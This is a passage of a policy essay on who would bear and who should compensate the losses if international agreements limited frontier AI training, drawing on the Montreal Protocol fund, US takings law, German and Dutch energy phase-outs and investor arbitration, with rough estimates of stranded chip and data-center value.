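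The offer to companies looks weaker than what DuPont got. Regulation moved DuPont's customers from a commodity to a more expensive product with fewer makers. Plan A pushes AI developers the other way, toward the commodity market that Kokotajlo expects. The scenario predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Chipmakers are in a position more like DuPont's, because they would sell into a growing market.

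The reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement who raised the possibility of a government takeover also doubts that a deal with China is compatible with private AI companies. He argues that a government that believed superintelligence was near would not leave it in private hands, and that one that didn't believe this would have no reason to make the deal. This seems hasty, because governments regularly let private companies build weapons and run nuclear power plants. But companies that expect a takeover later have less reason to support the agreement now.

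Critics of the scenario also question the bargain between governments. One objects that Plan A explains in detail how countries would monitor each other's chips and could destroy each other's data centers, but hardly explains how they would settle a disagreement without doing so. When countries in the scenario disagree about a training method, the outcome depends on whether most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critic thinks officials would hesitate to accept the definite new danger of a rival being able to cripple their economy in order to avoid an uncertain one.

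The plan's structure was left loose on purpose, on the grounds that even a loose agreement would be better than the present situation, and a more specific proposal would be welcome. The Multilateral Fund could be a model for one. Under its double-majority rule, an American-led group and a Chinese-led group could each block a decision, which both would want. But deadlock would be more dangerous than it is under the Montreal Protocol, where delaying a refrigerator project does little harm. The agreement would need a default for when the groups disagree, such as leaving the ceiling where it is.

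Other critics think there may be no terms both sides would accept, because China would refuse to lock in American superiority and America would refuse to give it up. The authors concede that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but say America would then have more. They put the chance that the deal breaks down or weakens significantly before 2040 at around 50 percent.

Smaller countries have the least assurance of receiving a share of the benefits. *Introducing Plan A* describes them as observers who don't quite vote, and says that sharing the benefits with them "isn't strictly necessary" because they can't do much with AI on their own. China and India got money and votes in 1990 because their growth could have wrecked the ozone treaty. Countries without such leverage have to hope that the two powers will still be generous after they no longer need those countries' signatures.

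### What could replace frontier training

DuPont's customers wanted refrigeration and air conditioning, and they hardly cared which chemical provided it. Many AI customers are similar. A hospital that wants help with paperwork, for example, doesn't need a frontier model. Companies could serve these customers with permitted models, so inference on those models is the obvious substitute. But companies already sell inference, so a limit would not give them a new product to sell. There would be no permitted substitute for tasks that only a more capable model can do.

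A closer equivalent to DuPont's new chemicals may be chips with built-in monitoring that inspectors can trust. This is an inference, since no published proposal presents such chips as compensation for the industry. If an agreement gave owners several years to replace unmonitored chips, manufacturers would gain a guaranteed market. Even if engineers could retrofit three-quarters of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, replacing the rest at $30,000 each would bring in $150 billion in sales. Chipmakers expecting those sales would have a reason to defend the agreement and to report competitors who kept selling unmonitored chips.

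The owners of the old chips would bear the cost of replacing them. Customers barely noticed when coolant became more expensive because it is a small part of the price of a refrigerator, but chips are a large part of the cost of a data center. A mandate that won Nvidia's support could therefore turn cloud companies against the agreement unless a fund paid for some of the replacements.

A substitute can also cause a different kind of harm. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses, spare the ozone layer but trap heat, some of them thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties agreed to reduce HFCs as well, and the Multilateral Fund is now paying for that transition. DuPont and its competitors could sell HFCs for decades before the limits came. If the parties to an AI agreement paid companies to build up a permitted product, they would want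 the right to restrict it later, and companies would invest less if they knew that.

### Where the money could come from

States could pay according to the UN scale of assessments, as they do for the ozone fund. This would be quick to set up, and the funding wouldn't depend on how the AI industry was doing. But donors can easily settle on half of what the experts ask for, as the 2026 negotiations show.

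A levy on inference revenue would put the cost on the companies that keep earning and the people who use their models. If all 20 million H100-equivalents were rented around the clock at $2 an hour, they would bring in about $350 billion a year. At half that revenue, a 1 percent levy would raise $1.75 billion a year, more than the ozone panel's highest estimate for a three-year period. Companies that use their own chips don't pay rent, so the levy would need a rule for valuing internal use. The fund would also depend on the growth of the industry it helps to restrain, so its managers might be slow to support tighter limits.

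Governments could instead auction some of the rights to run chips under a cap. If a right to run one H100-equivalent for a year were worth $5,000, auctioning a tenth of the world's stock would raise $10 billion a year. That is much more than the levy would raise, but if a training ban lowered rents, the rights might be worth almost nothing just when owners most needed help. Auctions also leave owners with less than free allocation does, so a government would have to decide whether it needed the support of existing owners more than that of the states and workers the fund would pay.

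A levy or an auction would probably work best alongside fixed contributions from states, which could pay for inspectors even in years when revenue was low. The US and Chinese governments would each want to collect the money from their own companies, so the international part of the fund would depend on both of them passing it on.

### Payments between rivals

The Multilateral Fund mostly moves money from rich countries to poor ones. For more than 30 years, the United States has helped pay Chinese factories to change the chemicals they use, and the two countries still argue about the fund's budget. At the July 2026 talks, China called for a budget that matched developing countries' needs, while the United States objected to "maximalist" estimates, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. This precedent may not carry over to AI, because the arrangement dates from when China was poor and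 refrigerators have little military value.

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to pay the other to limit AI. If a fund compensated losses, much of the money would go to American companies, which own a large share of the world's chips, so Chinese taxpayers would be paying a richer rival. If it paid according to national income, as the ozone fund does, Congress would have to send money to China. Either payment would also free up money the recipient could spend on its military.

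Countries have paid for a rival's disarmament when the rival was in trouble. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States spent billions of dollars helping Russia and its neighbors dismantle missiles and secure nuclear material. Russia was also short of cash but too rich to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so in 1998 ten donor countries offered it about $19 million to close its plants that made CFCs and related chemicals. Russia wanted the help, and the donors could see what they were paying for.

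North Korea is a less encouraging example. In 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea restarted its program, and nobody finished the reactors. Each side thought the other had broken the deal first.

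The United States and China could avoid paying each other by making matching cuts and leaving each government to compensate its own companies. If each had to retire a million chips, they could do it in ten steps of 100,000, with inspectors certifying each step before the next began. A country that cheated on one step would gain an advantage of at most 100,000 chips before the other stopped. The two countries could also trade things other than money, such as access to each other's markets, but if the United States relaxed its controls on advanced chips as part of a trade, China would get more of the hardware that the agreement is supposed to limit.

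An international fund would then be for the other countries, and some of those with the most to lose are rich. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, the Netherlands would lose sales of chipmaking machines, South Korea sales of memory chips, and Taiwan orders for processors. They would get nothing under the ozone fund's rules, which limit payments to developing countries. To compensate them, an AI fund would have to base payments on losses or guarantee these producers orders for monitored chips. Taiwan would be the hardest case because China would object to its signing as a state, yet the agreement could hardly work without Taiwan's factories.

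## Imposing limits without payment

Rival governments may never agree on who should pay into a compensation fund, and some people think owners shouldn't get any money. They argue that investors accepted the risk of limits on frontier AI when they put their money in, just as they accepted the risk of a recession or a better competitor. Taxpayers would pay nothing at first, but owners might sue for compensation.

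### Building on a flood plain

The best-known economic argument against paying comes from Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many ways like other uncertainty, which people normally leave to the market. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares it to the risk of flooding. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much near rivers, because they keep the profits in dry years and taxpayers cover the losses in wet ones. Economists call this moral hazard. In the same way, companies should invest less in a product that may turn out to be harmful, and promising to compensate them if it is banned removes their reason to be cautious.

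Suppose a data center costs $1 billion. It will earn $1.3 billion if governments allow frontier training and $400 million if they ban it, and investors put the chance of a ban at 40 percent. Without compensation, the expected earnings are 0.6 × $1.3 billion + 0.4 × $400 million, or $940 million, which is less than the data center costs, so nobody builds it. If the government promises to refund any part of the cost that the owner can't recover, the expected earnings rise to $1.18 billion and investors go ahead. The promise costs taxpayers $240 million on average and leads to another cluster that inspectors have to monitor.

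Investors do seem to count on being paid. Sen and von Schickfus studied how the value of German energy utilities changed as a plan to cut coal power developed. They found that investors accounted for the risk of stranded assets but also expected to be compensated for them.

Kaplow would leave owners to protect themselves by buying insurance or spreading their investments. Insurance against an AI ban might be hard to buy, because every insured cluster would lose value on the same day. But large companies usually have many shareholders who each own a little, so the losses would already be spread out. Kaplow also thinks the same reasoning should apply to gains. For example, Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, and nobody expects the owners to return the extra profit.

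If a government has to give some relief, Kaplow generally prefers cash to grandfathering, because a company that takes cash for a banned product at least stops making it. That counts against exempting existing frontier clusters from new limits. But his argument assumes that the ban is good policy and that investors know beforehand how the government will treat them. If the ban is a mistake, discouraging investment in advance does harm.

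### When to spare old equipment

Kaplow's colleague Steven Shavell is more sympathetic to owners of old equipment. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), he weighs the cost of replacing a safety device against the extra safety. Suppose a factory's old device leaves a 7 percent chance of an accident, and a new one would cost $20,000 and cut the chance to 5 percent. If an accident would do $700,000 of harm, the new device prevents only $14,000 of expected harm, so the factory should keep the old one. If the harm would be $900,000, a $22,000 device that cuts the chance to 4 percent is worth buying, because it prevents $27,000 of expected harm. Regulators should therefore let owners keep old equipment when the harm from an accident is below some threshold and require them to replace it when the harm is above.

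The equipment's resale value matters too. If the factory in the first example could sell its old device for $10,000, replacing it would become worthwhile. A training cluster that can switch to inference keeps much of its value, which weakens the argument for exempting it. Shavell also thinks exemptions for old power plants should have had a time limit, since old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve.

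Shavell disagrees with Kaplow about incentives. If the law told a firm which smoke scrubber to install, the firm didn't gamble on what the law would be, so exempting it from a later rule doesn't reward a bad gamble. This argument is hard to apply to AI companies, because no regulator told them to build clusters for frontier training. Shavell does agree with Kaplow that governments shouldn't use relief as insurance against changes in the law. For AI, his reasoning suggests that governments should stop frontier training but let clusters run models that do little harm, without compensating companies in either case.

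### Companies that warned about their own product

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI also publicly warned investors that they might lose their money and would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation," so anyone who invested on those terms has a weak claim to compensation.

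Paying these companies would also mean that people who never agreed to the danger pay the people who created it. Companies in other industries might learn that they can build something alarming and wait for the government to buy them out.

The warnings don't apply equally to all owners, however. A bank that lent money for a data center made no statement about extinction itself, although it could have read those made by others. Investors could also accept that AI is dangerous without expecting governments to ban it, and President Trump has told them that won't happen, most recently at the Shenzhen summit. Believing him was a worse bet than believing Hubinger, but it wasn't reckless.

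### What campaigners want to ban

The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence but opposes a ban on new American data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour object that companies could still use existing data centers or move abroad, and cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-2 has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. They also call a data center ban in one country unilateral disarmament, since computing power has many military and economic uses. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

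ControlAI's founder, Miotti, makes the same distinction in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He says the group's draft bill for Congress would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue.

Leahy and Alfour don't discuss what owners would lose. Neither does Miotti in an essay for Persuasion, nor PauseAI (2024), another campaign group, in its proposal for a treaty against training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Share prices already include hopes for future models, so a ban could lower them. That loss is easy to overlook because ControlAI presents the ban as covering something that doesn't exist yet. Data center owners would also lose money, even though the ban isn't aimed at them, because Leahy and Alfour want governments to monitor and regulate computing power, and suggest export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain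 size.

Senator Sanders has tried both approaches. In March 2026, he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), those safeguards include sharing AI companies' wealth with the public, which would take money from the owners. His later bill with Casar would ban superintelligence directly, but defines it broadly. According to MeriTalk, the definition covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developers would probably argue in court over whether that includes models they already sell.

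### What American law may require

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment clearly requires the government to pay for a house it seizes for a highway, but courts have more trouble with rules that reduce property's value without taking it from its owner. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that a court first asks whether the rule eliminated all economically beneficial use. If it didn't, the court considers how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure.

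Those three factors come from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owners could keep using the station as before.

The rule about eliminating all use comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Court held that a state must pay if it leaves land with no economic use, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. But the Court gave less protection to property other than land. It said an owner of such property should know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless," at least if the property's only economic use is sale.

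In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the US Supreme Court let Congress ban the sale of eagle feathers that traders had acquired legally. The traders could still keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them, so the government owed them no compensation.

The following three cases apply these decisions to chips, which no court has yet done.

If a use restriction, such as a ban on frontier training, cut the value of a cluster from $1 billion to $600 million, the owner would probably get no compensation. The chips could still earn money from inference, and courts have accepted larger percentage losses. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, Peter Mugler's brewery fell in value from $10,000 to $2,500, and the Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to pay him. An owner of land that was useless for anything but a frontier data center would have a better claim, because *Lucas*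 protects land.

A Texas lawsuit may show how courts treat such claims. Hill County imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and a company with rights to buy 800 acres there is seeking $100 million because it says the moratorium made those rights worthless, according to National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026). But in 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, so the company may have to rely on the *Penn Central* factors.

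The MIRI draft would make owners of small clusters move them into shared, monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues also want to keep most other computer hardware out of those facilities, so an owner might have to split up its equipment. It might then have to move again, because inspectors could later ask for further consolidation. If owners could choose among private facilities and kept control of their chips, a court would probably treat the move as a cost of complying with regulation. If the government took custody of the chips, the move would look much more like a seizure.

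Monitoring may also require compensation. In 1982, the Court held that New York had to compensate a landlord for a law that let a cable company permanently attach a small box and some wires to her building. It suggested that the result might have been different if the landlord had owned the equipment, so an AI law might avoid this problem by requiring owners to buy and own their monitoring devices. Regular visits by inspectors could also count as taking property, since the Court ruled in 2021 that California had taken growers' property by giving union organizers access to their land. The Court made an exception for reasonable inspections required as a condition of a license, but no court has decided whether that exception covers inspectors from China.

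If the government takes the chips, it almost certainly has to pay their market value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that growers had to hand over under a program to support prices. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, makes the same argument about Sanders's plan to take shares in AI companies.

The US government can sometimes destroy or ban property without compensation to prevent danger. In 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the Japanese, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners had no right to compensation. More recently, federal courts rejected claims from people who had to destroy or surrender bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster. *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"* argues that courts should ask whether the government took the property "for public use," in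 the Constitution's words, before they look for historical exceptions. Under that reading, a government that destroyed dangerous chips would have a better defense than one that used them for its own research. But the same chips can also do harmless work, and a court might not see an emergency in a ban that Congress had debated for two years.

Courts can also treat trade secrets as property, which matters if developers have to show their code to foreign inspectors. Musser recommends writing an arbitration procedure for compensation into AI laws. A federal appeals court once blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients and had no such procedure. Federal law lets owners sue the United States for money, so a court would probably leave a federal limit in force while it worked out what the government owed. A treaty couldn't remove the right to compensation,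 because the Constitution takes precedence.

### Nuclear power and coal in Europe

European courts focus less on whether a rule counts as a taking than on whether it puts a disproportionate burden on the owner. In 2002, Germany capped how much more electricity each of its nuclear plants could produce and let owners transfer these allowances between plants. In 2010, a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set closing dates for every plant, the last in 2022, without offering the owners any compensation.

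The Constitutional Court upheld most of that law in December 2016. It ruled that Germany hadn't expropriated the plants, since the state had acquired nothing, and that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident hadn't made German plants any less safe. Owners had no right to payment for the cancelled 12 years. But the closing dates left RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall unable to produce all the electricity they had been allotted in 2002, and the court held that the government had to make up for this. It also protected investments that owners had made in their plants between October 2010 and March 2011 because of the extension.

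The government's first attempt at a compensation law failed in the same court in 2020. In March 2021, the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

By similar reasoning, an AI developer would get no compensation for models it hoped to build. A company would have a stronger claim if a government had cancelled a fixed computing allowance it had granted the company, or had passed a law inviting the company to build. Governments that may later want to limit AI should therefore be careful about what they promise.

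The Netherlands gave the owners of three new coal plants time instead of money. A law of December 2019 banned coal power from 2030, although the plants had opened only a few years earlier. Their owners had ten years to earn back some of their costs and could switch to other fuels, such as wood. One old plant in Amsterdam had to stop burning coal within weeks, and its owner, Vattenfall, received €52.5 million.

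RWE, Uniper and Onyx, the owners of the three new plants, sued for compensation. In November 2022, the district court in The Hague ruled against them. It found that the ban interfered with their property but was proportionate, because the companies could have foreseen that the government would act on emissions and had a long transition period.

A government couldn't wait ten years to limit AI, but it could ban frontier training at once and give owners a few years to move their chips or end their contracts. That would make the limit easier to defend in court without leaving the most dangerous activity legal.

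### Claims by foreign investors

A foreign owner may be able to avoid national courts. Thousands of investment treaties let companies from one country bring claims against the government of another, usually before three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and the third presides. The arbitrators can order the government to pay damages if it expropriated an investment or treated the investor unfairly, but they can't repeal a law. Most countries will enforce the award.

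Vattenfall sought about €4.7 billion from Germany this way over the nuclear exit, until the 2021 settlement ended the case. RWE sought €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over the coal ban, and Uniper around €1 billion. Both companies dropped their claims before a decision, Uniper as a condition of its rescue by the German government in 2022, and RWE in 2023 after Germany's highest civil court ruled against arbitration of this kind between EU countries.

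Such claims can be large because arbitrators often award lost future profits. CCSI, a center at Columbia University that studies investment law, warns that when the rules don't explain how to account for climate risk, tribunals can follow the claimants' suggestions. AI claims would raise the same problem. For the data center in the earlier example, a tribunal that assumed no ban had ever been possible would award $900 million, the difference between the center's value without a ban ($1.3 billion) and with one ($400 million). A tribunal that counted the 40 percent chance of a ban would lower the first figure to $940 million and award $540 million.

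The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so most claims would involve other countries. Samsung, for example, could use the US trade agreement with South Korea to bring a claim over its chip factory in Texas. National Law Review advises foreign investors in data centers to arrange their treaty protection before a dispute is foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after the Australian government had announced plain cigarette packaging, and arbitrators dismissed its claim in 2015 because it had restructured too late. If governments said publicly that they were considering an AI limit, they could similarly stop companies from restructuring to gain treaty protection.

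An AI agreement could also exclude the claims outright, much as the trans-Pacific trade agreement lets its members refuse investor claims over tobacco controls. Investors could still sue under older treaties, so the parties would have to state that the new agreement overrides them. They would also need to cancel the clauses that keep protecting existing investments after a treaty ends. In the Energy Charter Treaty, under which Vattenfall and RWE sued, that protection lasts 20 years. In 2020, 23 EU countries took both steps for the investment treaties among themselves. An exclusion binds only the countries that join, so a company based elsewhere could still bring a claim under its home country's treaties.

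### A fair limit that never passes

People who would pay owners can accept much of this and still argue that even a fair limit can't prevent a catastrophe if industry blocks it. Climate economists have often overlooked the same problem. According to the Berlin School of Economics, a survey of four leading journals found that much research ignores stranded assets, even though they can affect whether effective policies get implemented.

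Suppose a limit has a 20 percent chance of passing without payment and a 30 percent chance if the government offers owners $100 billion. The government pays only if the limit passes, so the offer costs $30 billion on average. It is worth making if the limit's benefits would exceed $300 billion, and anyone who takes extinction seriously would value the limit far above that. This assumes that payment improves the chance of passage, which a later section examines.

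Kaplow has two doubts about buying off opponents. The money may go to whoever has the most political influence, and it can buy support for bad policies as easily as good ones. And if special interests expect a payment when they lose a favor, they have more reason to lobby for it. A government could limit the damage by paying only for assets that owners bought before it announced the plan, but investors in the next dangerous technology would still see that earlier investors were paid.

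Helping workers and regions is easier to defend. If a retirement fund has 4 percent of its money in an AI company that loses half its value, the fund loses 2 percent. A technician whose data center closes loses her whole wage, because she can't spread her risk across many employers the way a fund spreads its money across companies. She also didn't decide to build the data center, so supporting her does little to encourage anyone to build another. A county that borrowed money for schools because it expected tax revenue from a data center is in a similar position, although county officials may have encouraged the developer to build there.

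Governments can also protect the people who depend on a company without protecting its owners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, American regulators ensured that depositors got all their money back, but shareholders lost their investment. If an AI limit threatened a bank that had lent heavily to data centers, a government could protect its depositors in the same way. Shareholders would still have reason to fight the limit, and how hard they fight will depend partly on how much they could lose.

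## How much value the limits would strand

An owner asking for compensation will probably start with what it spent, because that number is large and easy to prove. But a company that paid $50 billion for a data center might lose almost nothing if it could keep renting out the chips at today's prices. If inspectors took the chips, it might lose more than $50 billion, since it expected to make a profit on them. A better measure is:

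Loss = earnings without the limit − earnings with the limit − costs avoided − resale value

Each term is a present value, meaning that money due later counts for less. "Earnings" means what customers pay, before running costs. Suppose a chip would have earned $20,000 over the rest of its life and cost $3,000 to run. If a limit shuts it down, so that it earns nothing, and the owner sells the parts for $1,000, the loss is $20,000 − $0 − $3,000 − $1,000, or $16,000. If the owner keeps running the chip, its resale value isn't subtracted.

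Spending can overstate or understate the value that limits would strand. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its 2026 budget to higher memory prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), and that money bought no extra computing power. Some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses. But spending leaves out the sales Nvidia expects in 2028, which a limit might prevent.

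The formula also requires a guess about what would have happened without the limit. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data center operators to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). If rents collapse in 2027 because companies built too much, the limit won't have caused that loss, though owners might well claim it did.

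### Chips and buildings

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, and they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Bank of America thinks the big operators could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

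Most of the cost of a new AI data center is chips and other computing equipment, which lose value quickly. The big cloud companies generally write off servers over five or six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was making them obsolete faster. Alphabet wrote off $5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while its capital spending was about $24 billion, according to the 2025 edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. A company that buys equipment four times as fast as it writes it off owns mostly new equipment, so a limit would take effect while much of that equipment's value was still on its books.

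Buildings and power connections last for decades, and a connection is worth a lot now because developers are in a hurry to open data centers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt American data center loses about $550 million in value if it opens a year late. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $5.5 billion. If a limit stopped the sale of new chips, nobody would pay extra to connect them sooner, and that premium would disappear even though the building hadn't changed.

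### Contracts and debt

By October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised to spend about $3.2 trillion in coming years, according to Bloomberg figures in Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started, and $1.9 trillion is for equipment, energy and other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, almost eight times what it was a year earlier. It was $902 billion at the end of July, according to Wallstreetcn's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*.

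The total includes items unrelated to data centers, such as content licenses and parts for Meta's consumer gadgets. It also adds up payments due over many years. About $390 billion of Meta's $800 billion is for data center leases lasting up to 30 years. If Meta paid that amount in equal installments over 30 years, it would pay $13 billion a year, and all the payments together would be worth about $123 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate.

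A contract also moves a loss from one company to another. Meta loses the rent if it has to keep paying for an empty building, but the landlord loses it if Meta can cancel the lease. An estimate that included both losses would count the same rent twice. Governments would still care who bears the loss, because Meta can pay rent out of its advertising income, while a landlord with a single tenant may go bankrupt.

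Most of the big companies can no longer pay for their data centers out of profits. Together, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, PYMNTS calculates, and only Microsoft covered its spending. The same five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Their lenders are probably safe, since these companies have other income.

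Lenders to smaller cloud companies face more risk. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds and industrial and enterprise customers nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion a quarter, while its sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). So a growing share of the world's chips belongs to companies that may have no other business to fall back on.

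### Share prices

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Its profit was $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*. Those figures imply about 24 billion shares. The shares traded at $159.30 after the results, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*, so the company was worth about $3.9 trillion. That is 15 times its current annual rate of profit, a low multiple for a company whose sales have just doubled, so investors seem to doubt already that such sales can last.

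AI developers' valuations depend much more on future growth. In October 2025, employees sold OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, when it expected revenue of about $13 billion for the year. A month earlier, investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion, when it was taking in about $5 billion a year. Both valuations were more than 35 times revenue. If the existing businesses were worth ten times revenue, a generous multiple for an ordinary software company, nearly three-quarters of each valuation depended on growth.

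Some of that growth could come from selling today's models to more people. If between half and all of that growth required better models, a permanent ban on training would threaten roughly 35 to 75 percent of a developer's value. The companies have grown a great deal since, so the dollar loss would be larger now.

Share prices are a poor basis for compensation because they move so much even without limits on AI. After the latest quarterly results, the four biggest data center operators lost almost $900 billion in market value, though no government had imposed limits, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Alphabet alone lost half a trillion dollars, well over twice its planned equipment spending this year. Share prices also include the value of a company's assets, so a government that compensated Amazon's shareholders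 for a fall in the share price and Amazon for its chips would pay for the chips twice.

### How much computing a training ban would release

The loss to chip owners depends heavily on how much capacity developers now use for work that a limit would forbid. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on inference. Less than $1 billion of the $5 billion went to final training runs for released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and unreleased models.

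A cap that stopped only the largest training runs would free very little computing capacity and would hardly affect chip owners. Restrictions on research, which the MIRI draft also contains, would put large numbers of chips back on the rental market.

The balance has probably shifted toward inference since 2024. Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute, four times as many as a year ago, according to Ynet's report on Alphabet's results. If research and training now take 40 to 70 percent of frontier developers' compute, a strict limit might release 15 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute, because frontier developers use less than half of it.

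The limit would release 3 to 6 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a large surplus but a manageable one because the industry is growing so fast. At $30,000 each, they are worth $90 billion to $180 billion, or between one and two fiscal quarters of Nvidia's data center sales. If cloud companies stopped buying chips for six months, growth in inference might use up most of the surplus. Nvidia's sales would fall sharply during those months, but the cloud companies would not be seriously harmed.

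How far rents fall in the meantime depends on how much more inference people buy when it gets cheaper. The table gives a simple calculation of the immediate fall, assuming there is a customer for every released chip.

| Extra inference bought for each 1 percent cut in price | Limit releases 15 percent of chips | Limit releases 30 percent of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Rents fall 8 percent | Rents fall 16 percent |
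| 1 percent | Rents fall 15 percent | Rents fall 30 percent |
| 0.5 percent | Rents fall 28 percent | Rents fall 51 percent |

Current demand looks strong enough to make the outcome in the last row unlikely. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 percent in a year, according to Finance.ua, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 percent. None of the 180 technology executives in the PYMNTS survey planned to cut their AI budgets. But customers may be spending partly to prepare for better models, and a training ban would remove that reason to spend.

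### A one-gigawatt site

The estimates below are rough calculations from published figures and stated assumptions, not forecasts by the companies or researchers named.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would earn about $24 billion a year. It would hold around 500,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent would earn about $2.40 an hour. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips would cost about $35 billion. The building and power are assumed to cost another $15 billion.

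Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the same model. Suppose the site costs $2 billion a year to run, including maintenance and staff. Suppose also that without a limit rents would fall by 30 percent a year as better chips arrived, and that the owner would replace the chips after five years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the five years of rent are worth $54 billion and the running costs come to $8 billion, so the chips are worth $46 billion to their owner on the day they start running.

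In the first scenario, training stops but inference continues and Nvidia keeps selling chips. Rents drop once, then fall by 30 percent a year as before. Running costs stay the same and the owner sells nothing, so the owner loses only rent. A 25 percent drop costs the owner a quarter of the $54 billion in rent, or $13 billion.

In the second scenario, new chip sales stop as well. Rents drop at first, but no better chips arrive to push them down further. Suppose rents then stay level, a tenth of the chips fail each year, and the owner runs the rest for seven years instead of five. After a 25 percent drop, the site earns $18 billion in the first year. By the fourth year it earns $13 billion, compared with $8 billion without the limit. Over seven years the rent is worth $68 billion. After two more years of running costs, the owner is $12 billion better off than without the limit.

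In the third scenario, the government withdraws the chips, so the owner loses all the rent and has nothing left to sell. It avoids $8 billion of running costs, which leaves a loss of $46 billion.

| Gain or loss on the chips | Rents drop 10 percent | Rents drop 25 percent | Rents drop 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $13 billion | Loss of $27 billion |
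| New chip sales also stop | Gain of $26 billion | Gain of $12 billion | Loss of $11 billion |
| Existing chips withdrawn | Loss of $46 billion | Loss of $46 billion | Loss of $46 billion |

The building and power connection need a separate estimate, which is mostly guesswork. If companies can still buy new chips, the owner will find tenants for a site with power, and might lose between nothing and $5 billion of the $15 billion. If no new chips are coming, the building will be empty once the old ones fail. A factory might use the power connection, but hardly anyone else needs a hall designed for liquid-cooled servers. A loss of $5 billion to $10 billion seems a reasonable estimate for the other two scenarios.

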